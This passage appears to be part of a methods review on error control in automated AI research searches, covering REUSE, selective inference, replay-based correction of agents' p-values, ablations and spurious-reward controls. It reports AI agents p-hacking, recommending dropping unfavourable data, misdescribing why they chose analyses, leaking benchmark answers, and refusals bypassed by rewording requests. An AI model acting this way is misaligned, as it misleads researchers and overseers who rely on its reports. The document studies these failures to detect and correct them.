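In Sargsyan's example of LORD, the target false discovery rate is 5% and the starting budget is 0.5%. The first threshold is 0.00027, so a change with a p-value of 0.00009 passes, which raises the next threshold to 0.00247. The second change has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails here, and the third threshold drops to 0.00057. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the false discovery rate was 41% with the fixed 5% test and about 1% with LORD.

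Sargsyan gives every hypothesis its own validation examples so that the guarantee still holds when an agent chooses its next idea after seeing earlier results. This uses a lot of data. Dividing 2,000 examples among 200 candidates leaves ten each. Even a candidate that won on all ten would have a p-value of about 0.001 (1/1,024), which is above the first threshold of 0.00027. The thresholds fall further without a discovery, so the search could never accept anything.

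Rules that reduce false discoveries can also reduce real ones. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that search for patterns in another model's behaviour, a related task in which nothing is promoted. Without error control, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. Testing the patterns on new queries and filtering them with a method called eBH brought the false share close to the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns for the same number of queries.

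### REUSE: counting every possible history

REUSE allows a search to test all its candidates on the same examples. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed it to keep the family-wise error rate below a chosen level even when the agent adapts to earlier decisions:

1. Before the search, draw an evaluation set that has had no influence on the agent, its development data or the starting system.
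2. In each round, compare each of the $K$ candidates with the current system, using the paired sign test.
3. If one or more candidates pass, promote the one with the largest measured gain.
4. Tell the agent only which candidate was promoted, if any. The agent may look at development data freely but receives no scores from the evaluation set.

The agent can still learn from the decisions. REUSE therefore uses the same kind of transcript counting as the Ladder and divides its error level among all the comparisons that could arise under any history of decisions.

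If the search has made $p$ promotions before round $t$, they could have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time. This makes $H = K^p\binom{t-1}{p}$ histories. For each candidate in round $t$, REUSE allows an error probability of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{H \times K} \times \frac{1}{t(t+1)} \times \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

The last two fractions divide the total error level $\alpha$ among rounds and numbers of promotions. The first of them adds up to 1 over all rounds, and the second over all numbers of promotions, so the error levels for all possible comparisons add up to at most $\alpha$.

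With an overall level of 0.05 and eight candidates, the budget for each candidate in round 1 is

$$\delta_{1,0} = \frac{0.05 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2}}{8} \approx 0.0016$$

By round 50, after two promotions, it is

$$\delta_{50,2} = \frac{0.05 \times \frac{1}{2{,}550} \times \frac{1}{12}}{1{,}176 \times 8^3} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about 3 in a trillion. REUSE spends half of each budget on the sign test and the other half on a lower confidence bound for the size of the gain. For a change that disagrees with the current system on 100 of 2,000 examples, the rules require:

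| Rule | Level of the test | Wins needed out of 100 | Measured gain needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | None | 51 | 0.1 |
| Fixed level | 0.05 | 59 | 0.9 |
| Bonferroni, 1,600 tests | 0.00003 | 71 | 2.1 |
| REUSE, round 1 | 0.0008 | 67 | 1.7 |
| REUSE, round 50 after two promotions | $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ | 84 | 3.4 |

Between these two rounds, REUSE's budget shrinks by a factor of more than 500 million, but the gain it requires only doubles. The probability of getting a gain by chance falls rapidly as the gain grows, so a few more wins provide much stronger evidence.

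Sun and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of rules based on thresholds, the threshold must rise with the number of promotions at roughly this rate. Their proof constructs an agent that combines small genuine improvements with random quirks that have no effect on average. When the rule promotes a candidate, the agent learns that the candidate's quirk happens to suit the evaluation set. After enough promotions, the agent submits a candidate that adds only these quirks. This candidate brings no real gain, but a rule whose threshold has risen too slowly will accept it. The agent can do this without seeing any scores, so hiding them is not enough to prevent overfitting.

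### How REUSE performed

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a table of measurements from forest land, where the task is to predict whether one particular type of tree cover grows there. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional machine-learning pipeline. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the researchers ran 30 seeds with each rule. They measured real gains on another 50,000 examples. With 2,000 examples in the evaluation set, the results were:

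| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all 30 runs | Final real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if its measured gain is positive | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| McNemar's test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE made no false promotions and gained as much as greedy acceptance. In further runs, Sun and colleagues varied how REUSE divided the error budget, and none of its 317 promotions was false. Bonferroni nearly matched REUSE once it had 10,000 examples, gaining 6.90 points to REUSE's 7.19.

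REUSE's large lead over Bonferroni with 2,000 examples probably has little to do with its error budget. REUSE first screened changes on 20,000 development examples, and tested a change on the evaluation set only if it clearly beat the current system in that screen. In ten further runs with the same settings, only about four changes per run passed. With a single candidate per test, the budget for a fourth test after two promotions is about 7 in 100,000, far more than 3 in a trillion. The agents using the other rules also saw development scores, but their candidates did not have to pass this screen.

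Sun and colleagues also ran REUSE without this screen, testing one candidate in every round. With 2,000 examples, this version made 30 promotions in 30 runs, while Bonferroni made 38. The screen therefore seems to explain most of REUSE's advantage, and Bonferroni might have done much better with the same screen.

The final test mattered more when the screen was weak. In ten runs, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and sent any change that looked positive on it to the 10,000-example evaluation set. REUSE accepted 47 changes, all real improvements, and rejected all nine that brought no gain. Without the final test, the search accepted six false improvements, though its final gain was not significantly different from REUSE's.

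The experiment covers one task with tabular data and a small proposer model. A stronger agent could find better changes or learn more from the decisions. Searches that train neural networks also have more sources of noise.

### Why stricter rules did not produce better systems

Hu and Tang studied loops that rewrite instructions, and compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first was McNemar's test at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best candidate on half of the search set and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. The third was a Bayesian rule that estimated each candidate's real effect, using earlier runs to learn how good proposals usually were.

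They ran each rule with eight seeds on four combinations of model and task. The table pools the accepted changes and averages the final gains over the four combinations. A change counts as harmful if it lowered accuracy on the 600 examples outside the search:

| Rule | Harmful changes, 16 search examples | Final gain (points) | Harmful changes, 64 search examples | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
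| Greedy acceptance | 19 of 69 | 7.2 | 34 of 111 | 9.3 |
| McNemar's test | 0 of 3 | 2.0 | 5 of 28 | 7.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 5 of 31 | 5.6 | 16 of 60 | 8.6 |
| Bayesian rule | 15 of 50 | 5.0 | 25 of 82 | 8.1 |

All three stricter rules accepted fewer harmful changes than greedy acceptance, but none had a higher average gain. With 16 examples, McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs. The differences between greedy acceptance and the other two rules could be due to noise. The study could reliably detect an advantage of about three points for the Bayesian rule but may have missed a smaller one. Hu and Tang did not test REUSE.

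These results are compatible with REUSE's guarantee, because avoiding every false promotion is a different aim from ending with the best system. Rejecting a real improvement of several points can do more harm than accepting several slightly harmful changes. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 examples, the worst change accepted by the best-of-eight rule lowered performance by 0.89 points, and the real gains easily outweighed such losses.

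Hu and Tang derive a formula for the threshold that maximises the expected gain from a single decision. If the candidates' true effects have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and their measurements have independent errors with standard deviation $e$, the loop should accept the best candidate when its measured gain exceeds

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

If proposals have no effect on average, the threshold is zero and greedy acceptance is best. If they lower accuracy by two points on average and $e$ equals $s$, the threshold is two points. A test at the 5% level requires a gain of about $1.64e$, however good or bad the proposals usually are.

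Stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang drew new examples for each decision. With 16 examples, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. This advantage may disappear in a full run because the loop reuses its examples. If the current instruction was accepted partly through luck, it keeps its inflated score and new candidates have to beat that score, so greedy acceptance becomes stricter without any change to the rule.

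An exploratory comparison with three seeds fits this explanation. When the loop drew a new search set every round, greedy acceptance made 33 changes instead of 16, and the final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. But these runs also had fewer valid candidates.

If only the final system matters, a loop can accept changes generously and check the result on sealed data. A guarantee for each change is more useful when people will reuse the changes separately or record them as discoveries. A strict rule can also protect the final system when real improvements are rare and most proposals would make the system worse.

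### What the guarantees cover

REUSE guarantees, with 95% probability, that every promoted change is an improvement, but the improvement may be tiny. It also adds up its lower confidence bounds to certify a minimum total gain. In the ten further runs, this certified minimum averaged 0.74 points, while the measured gain was 6.38.

Like the guarantee for one-bit feedback, this one applies only to the population the evaluation examples came from. In the Covertype experiment, the evaluation set and the data used to measure real gains were random splits of the same dataset, and Sun and colleagues trained every pipeline once, with the same seed. The results therefore don't show whether the changes would help on another dataset, with a larger model, or after retraining with a new seed.

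## Can a significance test be trusted after an agent has chosen the analysis?

Rules such as PACE and REUSE assume that someone fixed the test before the search began. But an agent often chooses the test too, including the metric, the examples to count and the baseline to beat. If it makes these choices after seeing the results, the p-value can be far too small, even if the agent ran only one test and ran it correctly. Most remedies require either a plan made in advance or an exact description of how the agent chooses. A method published in November 2026 requires neither, because it reruns the agent on random parts of the data and counts how often the agent makes the same choice. However, it takes hundreds of reruns, which is too many for a search that trains models for days.

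### The garden of forking paths

Suppose an agent has trained a model with and without a rule that filters out misleading training examples. It plots the results, sees a larger gain in mathematics than in coding, and tests whether chance could explain the gain in mathematics, but doesn't test the gain in coding. With a different sample of problems, coding might have shown the larger gain, and the agent would have tested that instead. A filter with no effect therefore has two chances to produce a significant gain. If the two gains vary independently and the agent always tests the larger one, a one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false positive 9.75% of the time ($1 - 0.95^2$).

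A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no effect and researchers repeat the whole procedure on new data. That procedure includes the choices they would have made if the data had looked different, so counting the tests they actually ran doesn't reveal how misleading the p-value is. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths in 2013. It doesn't require dishonesty, since each choice can be sensible given the data. P-hacking is the more blatant version, in which someone tries analyses until one is significant and reports only that one.

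Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated how much such freedom matters. They generated data with no real effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level. The machine-learning counterparts in the table are not from their paper:

| Choice left open | False positives | Counterpart in machine learning |
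|---|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% | Which metric to report |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test | 7.7% | When to stop adding seeds or test examples |
| Whether to adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | Whether to report a gain on one subset of problems |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% | Which baseline to compare with |
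| All four | 60.7% | |

The checkpoint is another analysis choice that an agent can exploit. The gap between two models fluctuates during training, so an agent that may compare them after either 8,000 or 10,000 steps can pick whichever checkpoint gives the more favorable result. Many machine-learning papers report no p-values, but a claim that a gain exceeds the noise has the same weakness.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help company staff analyse online experiments. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, or whether there were valid reasons to drop a particular date. Asher and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request in this way can get past a coding agent's refusal to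 p-hack.

### Planning, splitting and correcting for every possible analysis

The simplest remedy is to specify the analysis before anyone sees the results. This needs no extra data, but the plan may turn out to be poor, for instance if both models get nearly every question on the chosen benchmark right. It also works only if the results are still unknown, because otherwise a researcher can try many configurations of a public language model on an existing dataset and then "preregister" the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes committing to an analysis that will run on a future model.

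With sample splitting, the agent can explore freely on one part of the data, then test its chosen analysis on the rest, which stays sealed until then. The test is less precise because it uses less data. If a test on all the data would detect a certain gain 80% of the time, a test on half the data would detect it only 51% of the time. If the agent also chose between training runs, the final test needs new seeds as well as new examples.

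Simultaneous inference uses all the data but sets a threshold high enough for every analysis the agent might have chosen. If the agent can choose among five metrics, four subsets, ten checkpoints and three baselines, there are 600 possible analyses, and a Bonferroni correction raises the required gain from 2.0 standard errors to 3.9. Many of these analyses would give similar results, so the correction is stricter than it has to be. For linear regression, Berk and colleagues (2013), in *Valid Post-Selection Inference*, set a less strict threshold by accounting for correlations between the possible tests. Their guarantee holds however the analyst chooses, but someone has to list the possible analyses before seeing the data.

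### A p-value that allows for the choice

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) develops conditional selective inference, which corrects a significance test for how the analyst chose the analysis. The corrected p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, calculated only over datasets that would have led to the same analysis.

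In the filtering example, suppose the gain in mathematics is 2.0 standard errors. The usual one-sided p-value is 0.023. If the filter does nothing, mathematics shows the larger gain half the time. The chance that it does so with a gain of at least 2.0 standard errors is half of $1 - 0.9772^2$, where 0.9772 is the chance that a single gain stays below 2.0. The corrected p-value is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{gain} \geq 2.0 \mid \text{mathematics chosen}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\,(1 - 0.9772^2)}{\frac{1}{2}} = 0.045$$

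This calculation assumes that the filter has no effect on coding either. If the filter improves coding, mathematics can come out ahead only with an unusually lucky result, and the p-value needs a larger correction. Exact methods avoid the assumption by holding the coding result fixed at its observed value. The agent then chooses mathematics whenever its gain exceeds that value, so the relevant distribution is a normal curve cut off at the coding result. If the coding gain was 1.0 standard error, the corrected p-value is $0.0228 / 0.1587 = 0.14$. It depends heavily on how close the runner-up came:

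| Gain in coding (standard errors) | Corrected p-value for mathematics |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.027 |
| 0.0 | 0.046 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 |

When coding did badly, the agent would have chosen mathematics almost regardless of its exact result, so the choice adds little information about that result. When coding did nearly as well, the agent chose mathematics only because its gain was high, so that gain is much weaker evidence that the filter works. The last row shows the drawback of holding the runner-up's result fixed, since a filter that looks promising on both subjects gets a p-value of 0.34.

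Sample splitting is a special case of this approach in which the analyst holds the entire first part of the data fixed. Fithian, Sun and Taylor show that this discards usable information, because the first part usually contains evidence that the choice of analysis did not use up.

A computer can work out the cut-offs for an ordinary algorithm. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) does this by running the algorithm along a line of hypothetical datasets and recording where the result of each comparison would change. The algorithm must be deterministic and consist of basic arithmetic and comparisons. An agent meets neither condition, because it generates text partly at random and its choice can depend on a plot or the name of a variable.

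### What agents report when there is nothing to find

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested how strongly agents select. They simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants at four sites. The data contained nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and invited it to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants.

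| Agent | Trials with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less | Significant reports that opened without a concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% |

The tests themselves worked properly. When the researchers ran the analyses Luna had chosen on new simulated trials, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The excess came from choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

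The prompt invited a search and asked the agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so these rates don't show that agents p-hack on their own initiative. In more than half of its reports of a significant result, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in the opening that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance. But an automated research loop that reads only the p-value would miss that warning.

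### The selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value without describing how the agent chooses. Let $q$ be the analysis that the agent reported, $p_q$ the p-value that this analysis gives on a random dataset, and $Q$ the analysis that the agent would choose on that dataset. If there is no effect, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(p_q \leq u \mid Q = q) = \Pr(p_q \leq u)\,\frac{\Pr(Q = q \mid p_q \leq u)}{\Pr(Q = q)} = u\,\lambda(u)$$

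The first factor equals $u$ because a valid p-value falls below $u$ with probability $u$. The fraction is the selection multiplier, $\lambda(u)$, which is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at most $u$, divided by the overall probability that the agent chooses it. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times this multiplier.

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the p-value, the multiplier is 1 and no correction is necessary. In the filtering example, the agent chooses mathematics half the time overall but 98.9% of the time when the mathematics p-value is at most 0.023. The multiplier is therefore 1.98, and the corrected p-value is again 0.045.

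### Running the agent again

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the multiplier with fresh copies of the agent, which have no memory of the first attempt:

1. Save the agent's chosen analysis as a program, and run it on many random subsamples of the data.
2. Sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is no higher than the original, and unfavourable ones.
3. Give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and one subsample each, and let them choose their own analyses.
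4. Have each copy describe its analysis, then check whether it matches the original.

If $a_1$ is the share of matches on favourable subsamples and $a_0$ the share on unfavourable ones, then

$$\lambda(u) = \frac{a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

The weights $u$ and $1-u$ are needed because favourable datasets are rare when there is no effect, but the researchers deliberately collect enough of them to compare.

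The subsamples have to look like genuine data. The bootstrap method draws examples with replacement, which creates duplicates that an agent may notice. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation no longer matched the data, and spent time trying to reconcile the two. The researchers therefore drew subsamples without replacement and updated the documentation for each one.

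In one application, GPT-6-Luna analysed surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries to prepare a brief on whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. The brief was for a team that favoured more open immigration. The agent ran the same regression on six measures of support, and all six estimates were negative. It led with support for helping the unemployed because that estimate was the clearest (p = 0.0123). The agent had described the additional regressions as a check on breadth and denied that the results were driving its decisions.

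The researchers then ran the agent on 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable subsamples of 16 countries each. It chose the same analysis on 79 of the favourable ones (15.8%) and 32 of the unfavourable ones (6.4%), so

$$\lambda = \frac{0.158}{0.0123 \times 0.158 + 0.9877 \times 0.064} = 2.42$$

The corrected p-value is $0.0123 \times 2.42$, or about 0.03, so the result remained significant even though the agent, contrary to its own account, had selected partly on significance. A multiplier above 4 would have pushed the p-value past 0.05.

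Selection was much stronger in the simulated trials. Where the researchers could estimate a multiplier, its median was 19, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. With 640 reruns per analysis, the corrected test was significant in 5.1% of the trials, down from 98%.

The correction also misses some real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a moderate effect on employment, a test planned in advance detected it in 79% of trials and the corrected test in 50%. For a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. A planned test using half the data would detect the moderate effect about as often as the corrected test did. Sample splitting would probably do somewhat worse here, because an agent that explores only half the data is more likely to pick an outcome with no effect.

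### What replay assumes

The prompt must not depend on the data. If a user sees a disappointing result and asks the agent to try another time period, the user has also helped choose the analysis, and rerunning the agent doesn't reproduce the user's decision. Requests to drop inconvenient dates from online experiments cause the same problem.

Having a person approve the agent's choices doesn't provide an independent check. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes an experiment in which 50 practitioners analysed data with an agent. At each decision, the agent leaned towards one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The practitioners followed the agent's lean on 86% of analytical decisions, and more than half of them rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

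Selection must also be stable, meaning that the multiplier on the subsamples must be close to the one for the full data, or at least no smaller. This can fail when there are other effects the agent could select. An effect of 3 standard errors in the full data typically shrinks to about 0.9 standard errors in a subsample a tenth of the size, so the agent may choose among different analyses than it did originally. More reruns can't fix this mismatch. The proof also requires the subsamples to become a vanishing share of the data as the dataset grows. In the immigration example, they contained more than a third of the countries, so the guarantee is only a rough guide there.

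The method works only if the agent, when rerun, chooses the same analysis often enough for researchers to count the matches. In 19 of the 99 usable simulated trials, no rerun matched the original, so there was no estimate and the finding counted as not significant. The method also assumes that the data consist of independent units, which rules out most time series, and that agents describe their analyses accurately.

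### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often notice that they have run many tests and apply a correction, but they count only the tests they ran on the data they saw. With other data they would have run different tests, so the count itself depends on chance.

Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol the data from a classic study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked for the most statistically compelling finding the agent could justify. Sol reported a p-value of 0.027 and counted 26 tests, then multiplied the two to correct for multiple testing, which gave 0.70. When the researchers reran Sol on subsamples of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Between a quarter and roughly a third of the reruns chose an analysis that was not among the original 26, so correcting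 for those 26 did not guarantee a valid p-value. A complete list would have included at least the 129 different analyses that appeared across the reruns, and correcting for even 38 raises the p-value to 1. Replay gave 0.053 because it measured how much the choice of this particular analysis depended on the result.

The agents were also inconsistent about using their corrections. In the trials with no effects, GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings. The other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs but never returned the corrected p-value as their main result. The corrected value appeared in the opening of at most a quarter of each agent's reports of significant findings.

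An agent's own correction for multiple tests can discard real findings. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other 9. Sol judged 30 of the 49 findings significant. A correction based on how often Sol reports that analysis when there is no effect would have kept 39.

### Agents that did not select

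The amount of selection varies with the model and the task, so a model that shows none on one task may still show it on another. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, a multiplier of 1.72. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its own on about 90% of both, a multiplier of 1.00, and in nearly all of its runs it declined the request to lead with the most compelling result. It mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of the runs, so it might have remembered the published analysis, but the multiplier was still 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. On a different task, the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the trials with no effects.

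In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave four models the same data and described the same hypotheses in prompts that ranged from sceptical to openly encouraging p-hacking. Across three datasets, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes. These figures exclude the third of the 4,946 runs that an AI auditor rejected as invalid, including 57% of those with the most extreme prompt. An audit for errors can't remove this kind of bias, because each surviving analysis may be defensible on its own. The models were older ones, though, and findings about how prompts affect agents can go out of date quickly.

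In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned agents political views and had them analyse the immigration data. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Gunsilius and colleagues obtained similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original study. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, however, no agent reported a significant result that favoured its assigned view. Luna also found significant effects in 98% of the empty trials, so an agent that resists a political slant can still select analyses for significance.

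Bertran and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both propose judging a result against the whole range of plausible analyses, which agents can now produce with little effort. This can reveal that a conclusion depends on one unusual choice, but it doesn't yield an error rate. Jessica (2026) explains why in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on Gelman's blog. The analyses are not random draws from any population, so the fraction that are significant has no clear meaning. Someone could raise or lower that fraction by adding more variants of one analysis.

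### What replay would cost in machine learning

Gunsilius and colleagues used between 240 and 3,000 reruns per finding, which is affordable when an agent only has to run some regressions. Anthropic's April search cost $18,000, so even 240 reruns of it would cost more than $4 million. Sorting the subsamples could also take a long time. If a worthless method has a p-value of 0.01, researchers would have to run the final analysis about 4,000 times to find 40 favourable subsamples. This is quick for a regression but slow if each run means training a model.

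A full replay would probably fail even with unlimited compute. The calculation needs reruns that reach the same analysis, and an agent that invents training methods may never invent the same one twice. Having few seeds is another obstacle. If researchers have only ten training runs, a one-tenth subsample contains a single run.

A version that needs less compute would cover only the analysis of the finished models. Researchers could save each model's predictions on every test example at every checkpoint, then give fresh copies of the agent random subsets of the examples. Each copy would choose the metric, subset, checkpoint and baseline again, without training anything. This would measure how much the agent selected during the analysis, but it would miss any selection during the search, when the agent used earlier scores to decide which methods to build.

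Testing on a sealed set with a few new seeds accounts for that earlier selection with far less work than replaying the search, provided that someone commits to the analysis before looking at the results. Machine learning researchers can often collect more test examples, which also reduces the precision lost by splitting the data. Replaying the search is more useful where fresh data are unavailable and each analysis is quick, as with historical surveys.

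## Did the gain come from the method or from something else?

A gain that repeats on fresh data and fresh seeds is real, but the method may not have caused it. In the earlier filtering example, the cause could be the extra passes over the data. A badly tuned baseline, a scoring bug or leaked labels can produce an equally stable gain. To rule these causes out, researchers change one thing at a time and check whether the gain survives:

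| Possible cause | Control | Result that counts against the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly tuned baseline | Tune training on all the data as thoroughly as the filter | The gain disappears |
| Extra compute | Give the baseline as many passes over each example | The baseline catches up |
| Another change in the agent's code | Remove the filter and keep everything else | The score stays the same |
| Any smaller dataset would do | Discard the same number of examples at random | Random removal helps as much |
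| Bug or leaked labels | Shuffle the search set's labels, then rerun training and scoring | The score stays above chance |

Shuffling the labels catches only code that reads the current labels or a scorer that ignores them. The agent that downloaded the FinQA answers would have passed this check, because its answers would no longer match the shuffled labels and its score would have dropped just as an honest agent's would. Catching that kind of leak takes new questions or someone who reads the code.

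### Equal tuning and compute for the baseline

Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, so that a search for one bird finds others of its species. By 2019, many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training formula from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, gave the contrastive loss and 13 other methods the same network and the same tuning. Each method got 50 rounds of automated tuning on validation data, then ten training runs with the best settings. The scores are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class:

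| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Best of the other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Products | 73.1 | 76.2 |

Equal tuning removed most of the claimed progress, though some newer methods kept a lead of three or four points on cars and products.

Many researchers had copied a low score for the contrastive loss from earlier papers instead of running it themselves. Musgrave and colleagues trace some of these scores to a 2016 implementation that used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch. In a batch of 32 images, that is 16 of the 496 possible pairs. A widely cited 2017 paper also used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on birds, while the competitors' network scored 41.1%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, now uses this episode as an example of the harm unfair comparisons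 can do.

An automated search makes unequal tuning more likely, because the agent spends its whole budget on the new method. If the agent tries 200 variants of a filter, the baseline should also get 200 trials of its own settings. The best version of each then needs a retest on data that neither search used.

The baseline also needs as much compute as the method uses when people run it. The best-documented method from Anthropic's April search combined the predictions of 16 trained students, so a fair baseline would also combine 16. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found a case where this kind of comparison reversed the conclusion. They studied automated searches for scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to solve one problem. On competition mathematics, every scaffold the searches found did worse on the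 test set than asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer.

### Removing one component at a time

An agent's winning program usually differs from the baseline in several ways, and the agent may credit the wrong one in its written summary. An ablation tests a component by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the scores. If removing a data filter, for example, doesn't lower the score, the filter did not produce the gain.

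Neural architecture search looks automatically for good network designs. In the late 2010s, papers in the field often introduced a search method together with a better training recipe, which made it hard to tell which one had produced the gain. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) separated the two in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. They trained randomly chosen designs on CIFAR-10 with recipes that ranged from basic to elaborate, and the choice of recipe changed accuracy by more than three points. On the same dataset, none of eight search methods beat random designs by more than 0.69 points.

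Ablations can mislead when two components do the same job. Removing either one changes little because the other makes up for it, so both look useless. Removing both at once reveals their shared contribution. Ablations also need enough runs, since a component that adds half a point will look useless in a comparison that can only detect differences of three points or more.

### Scrambling the signal that should matter

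Many methods are said to extract information from some signal, such as a reward or a weak teacher's labels. A scrambled-input control destroys that information and leaves everything else unchanged, so if the gain remains, the information did not cause it.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Normally, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. They replaced the reward with weaker or meaningless ones and measured the gain in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4%:

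| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding this model by coin flip raised its score by 20 points, a gain that anyone testing a new reward would have reported as a success. Only the additional 7.7 points gained by rewarding correct answers can be credited to the information in the reward.

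Correct rewards still helped in other tests. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when coin flips decided the rewards, and OLMo models improved clearly only with correct rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards also clearly outperformed the others for Qwen, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The failed control therefore casts doubt on one measurement, on one model and benchmark, and is a good reason to run the control on every model in the testbed.

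Researchers still disagree about why training with coin-flip rewards helps Qwen. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often writes Python code while reasoning, and that training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. At those rates, raising the share from 65% to 90% would add only about 8 points to accuracy, so the answers must also have improved in some other way.

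The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO limits how far each update can shift the model's probabilities, and this limit favours behaviours that are already common. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect with a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the model was already more likely to choose, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, behaved as expected.

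Leaked test problems could also explain the gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which researchers showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found weaker signs of the same leak in Qwen3-8B. Another proposed explanation is that stronger models suffer less from bad rewards because more of their answers are right anyway. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that this cannot fully explain the results, because two versions of OLMo-2 had different outcomes after training on identical answers with identical random rewards.

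The size of the gain is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most had underreported the starting model's accuracy. The causes included unsuitable prompts, answer formats and sampling settings. In several cases, the trained model's score was lower than the starting model's properly measured score. But better settings might raise the trained model's score too, so a fair test would measure both models the same way. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models, which would make this possible.

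Researchers could use the same control for learning from a weak teacher by shuffling the teacher's labels and rerunning the method. A method that learns from the teacher should then fail, but the dataset shortcuts that Anthropic's agents found would probably still score well because they didn't need the labels.

### Comparing a search with independent draws

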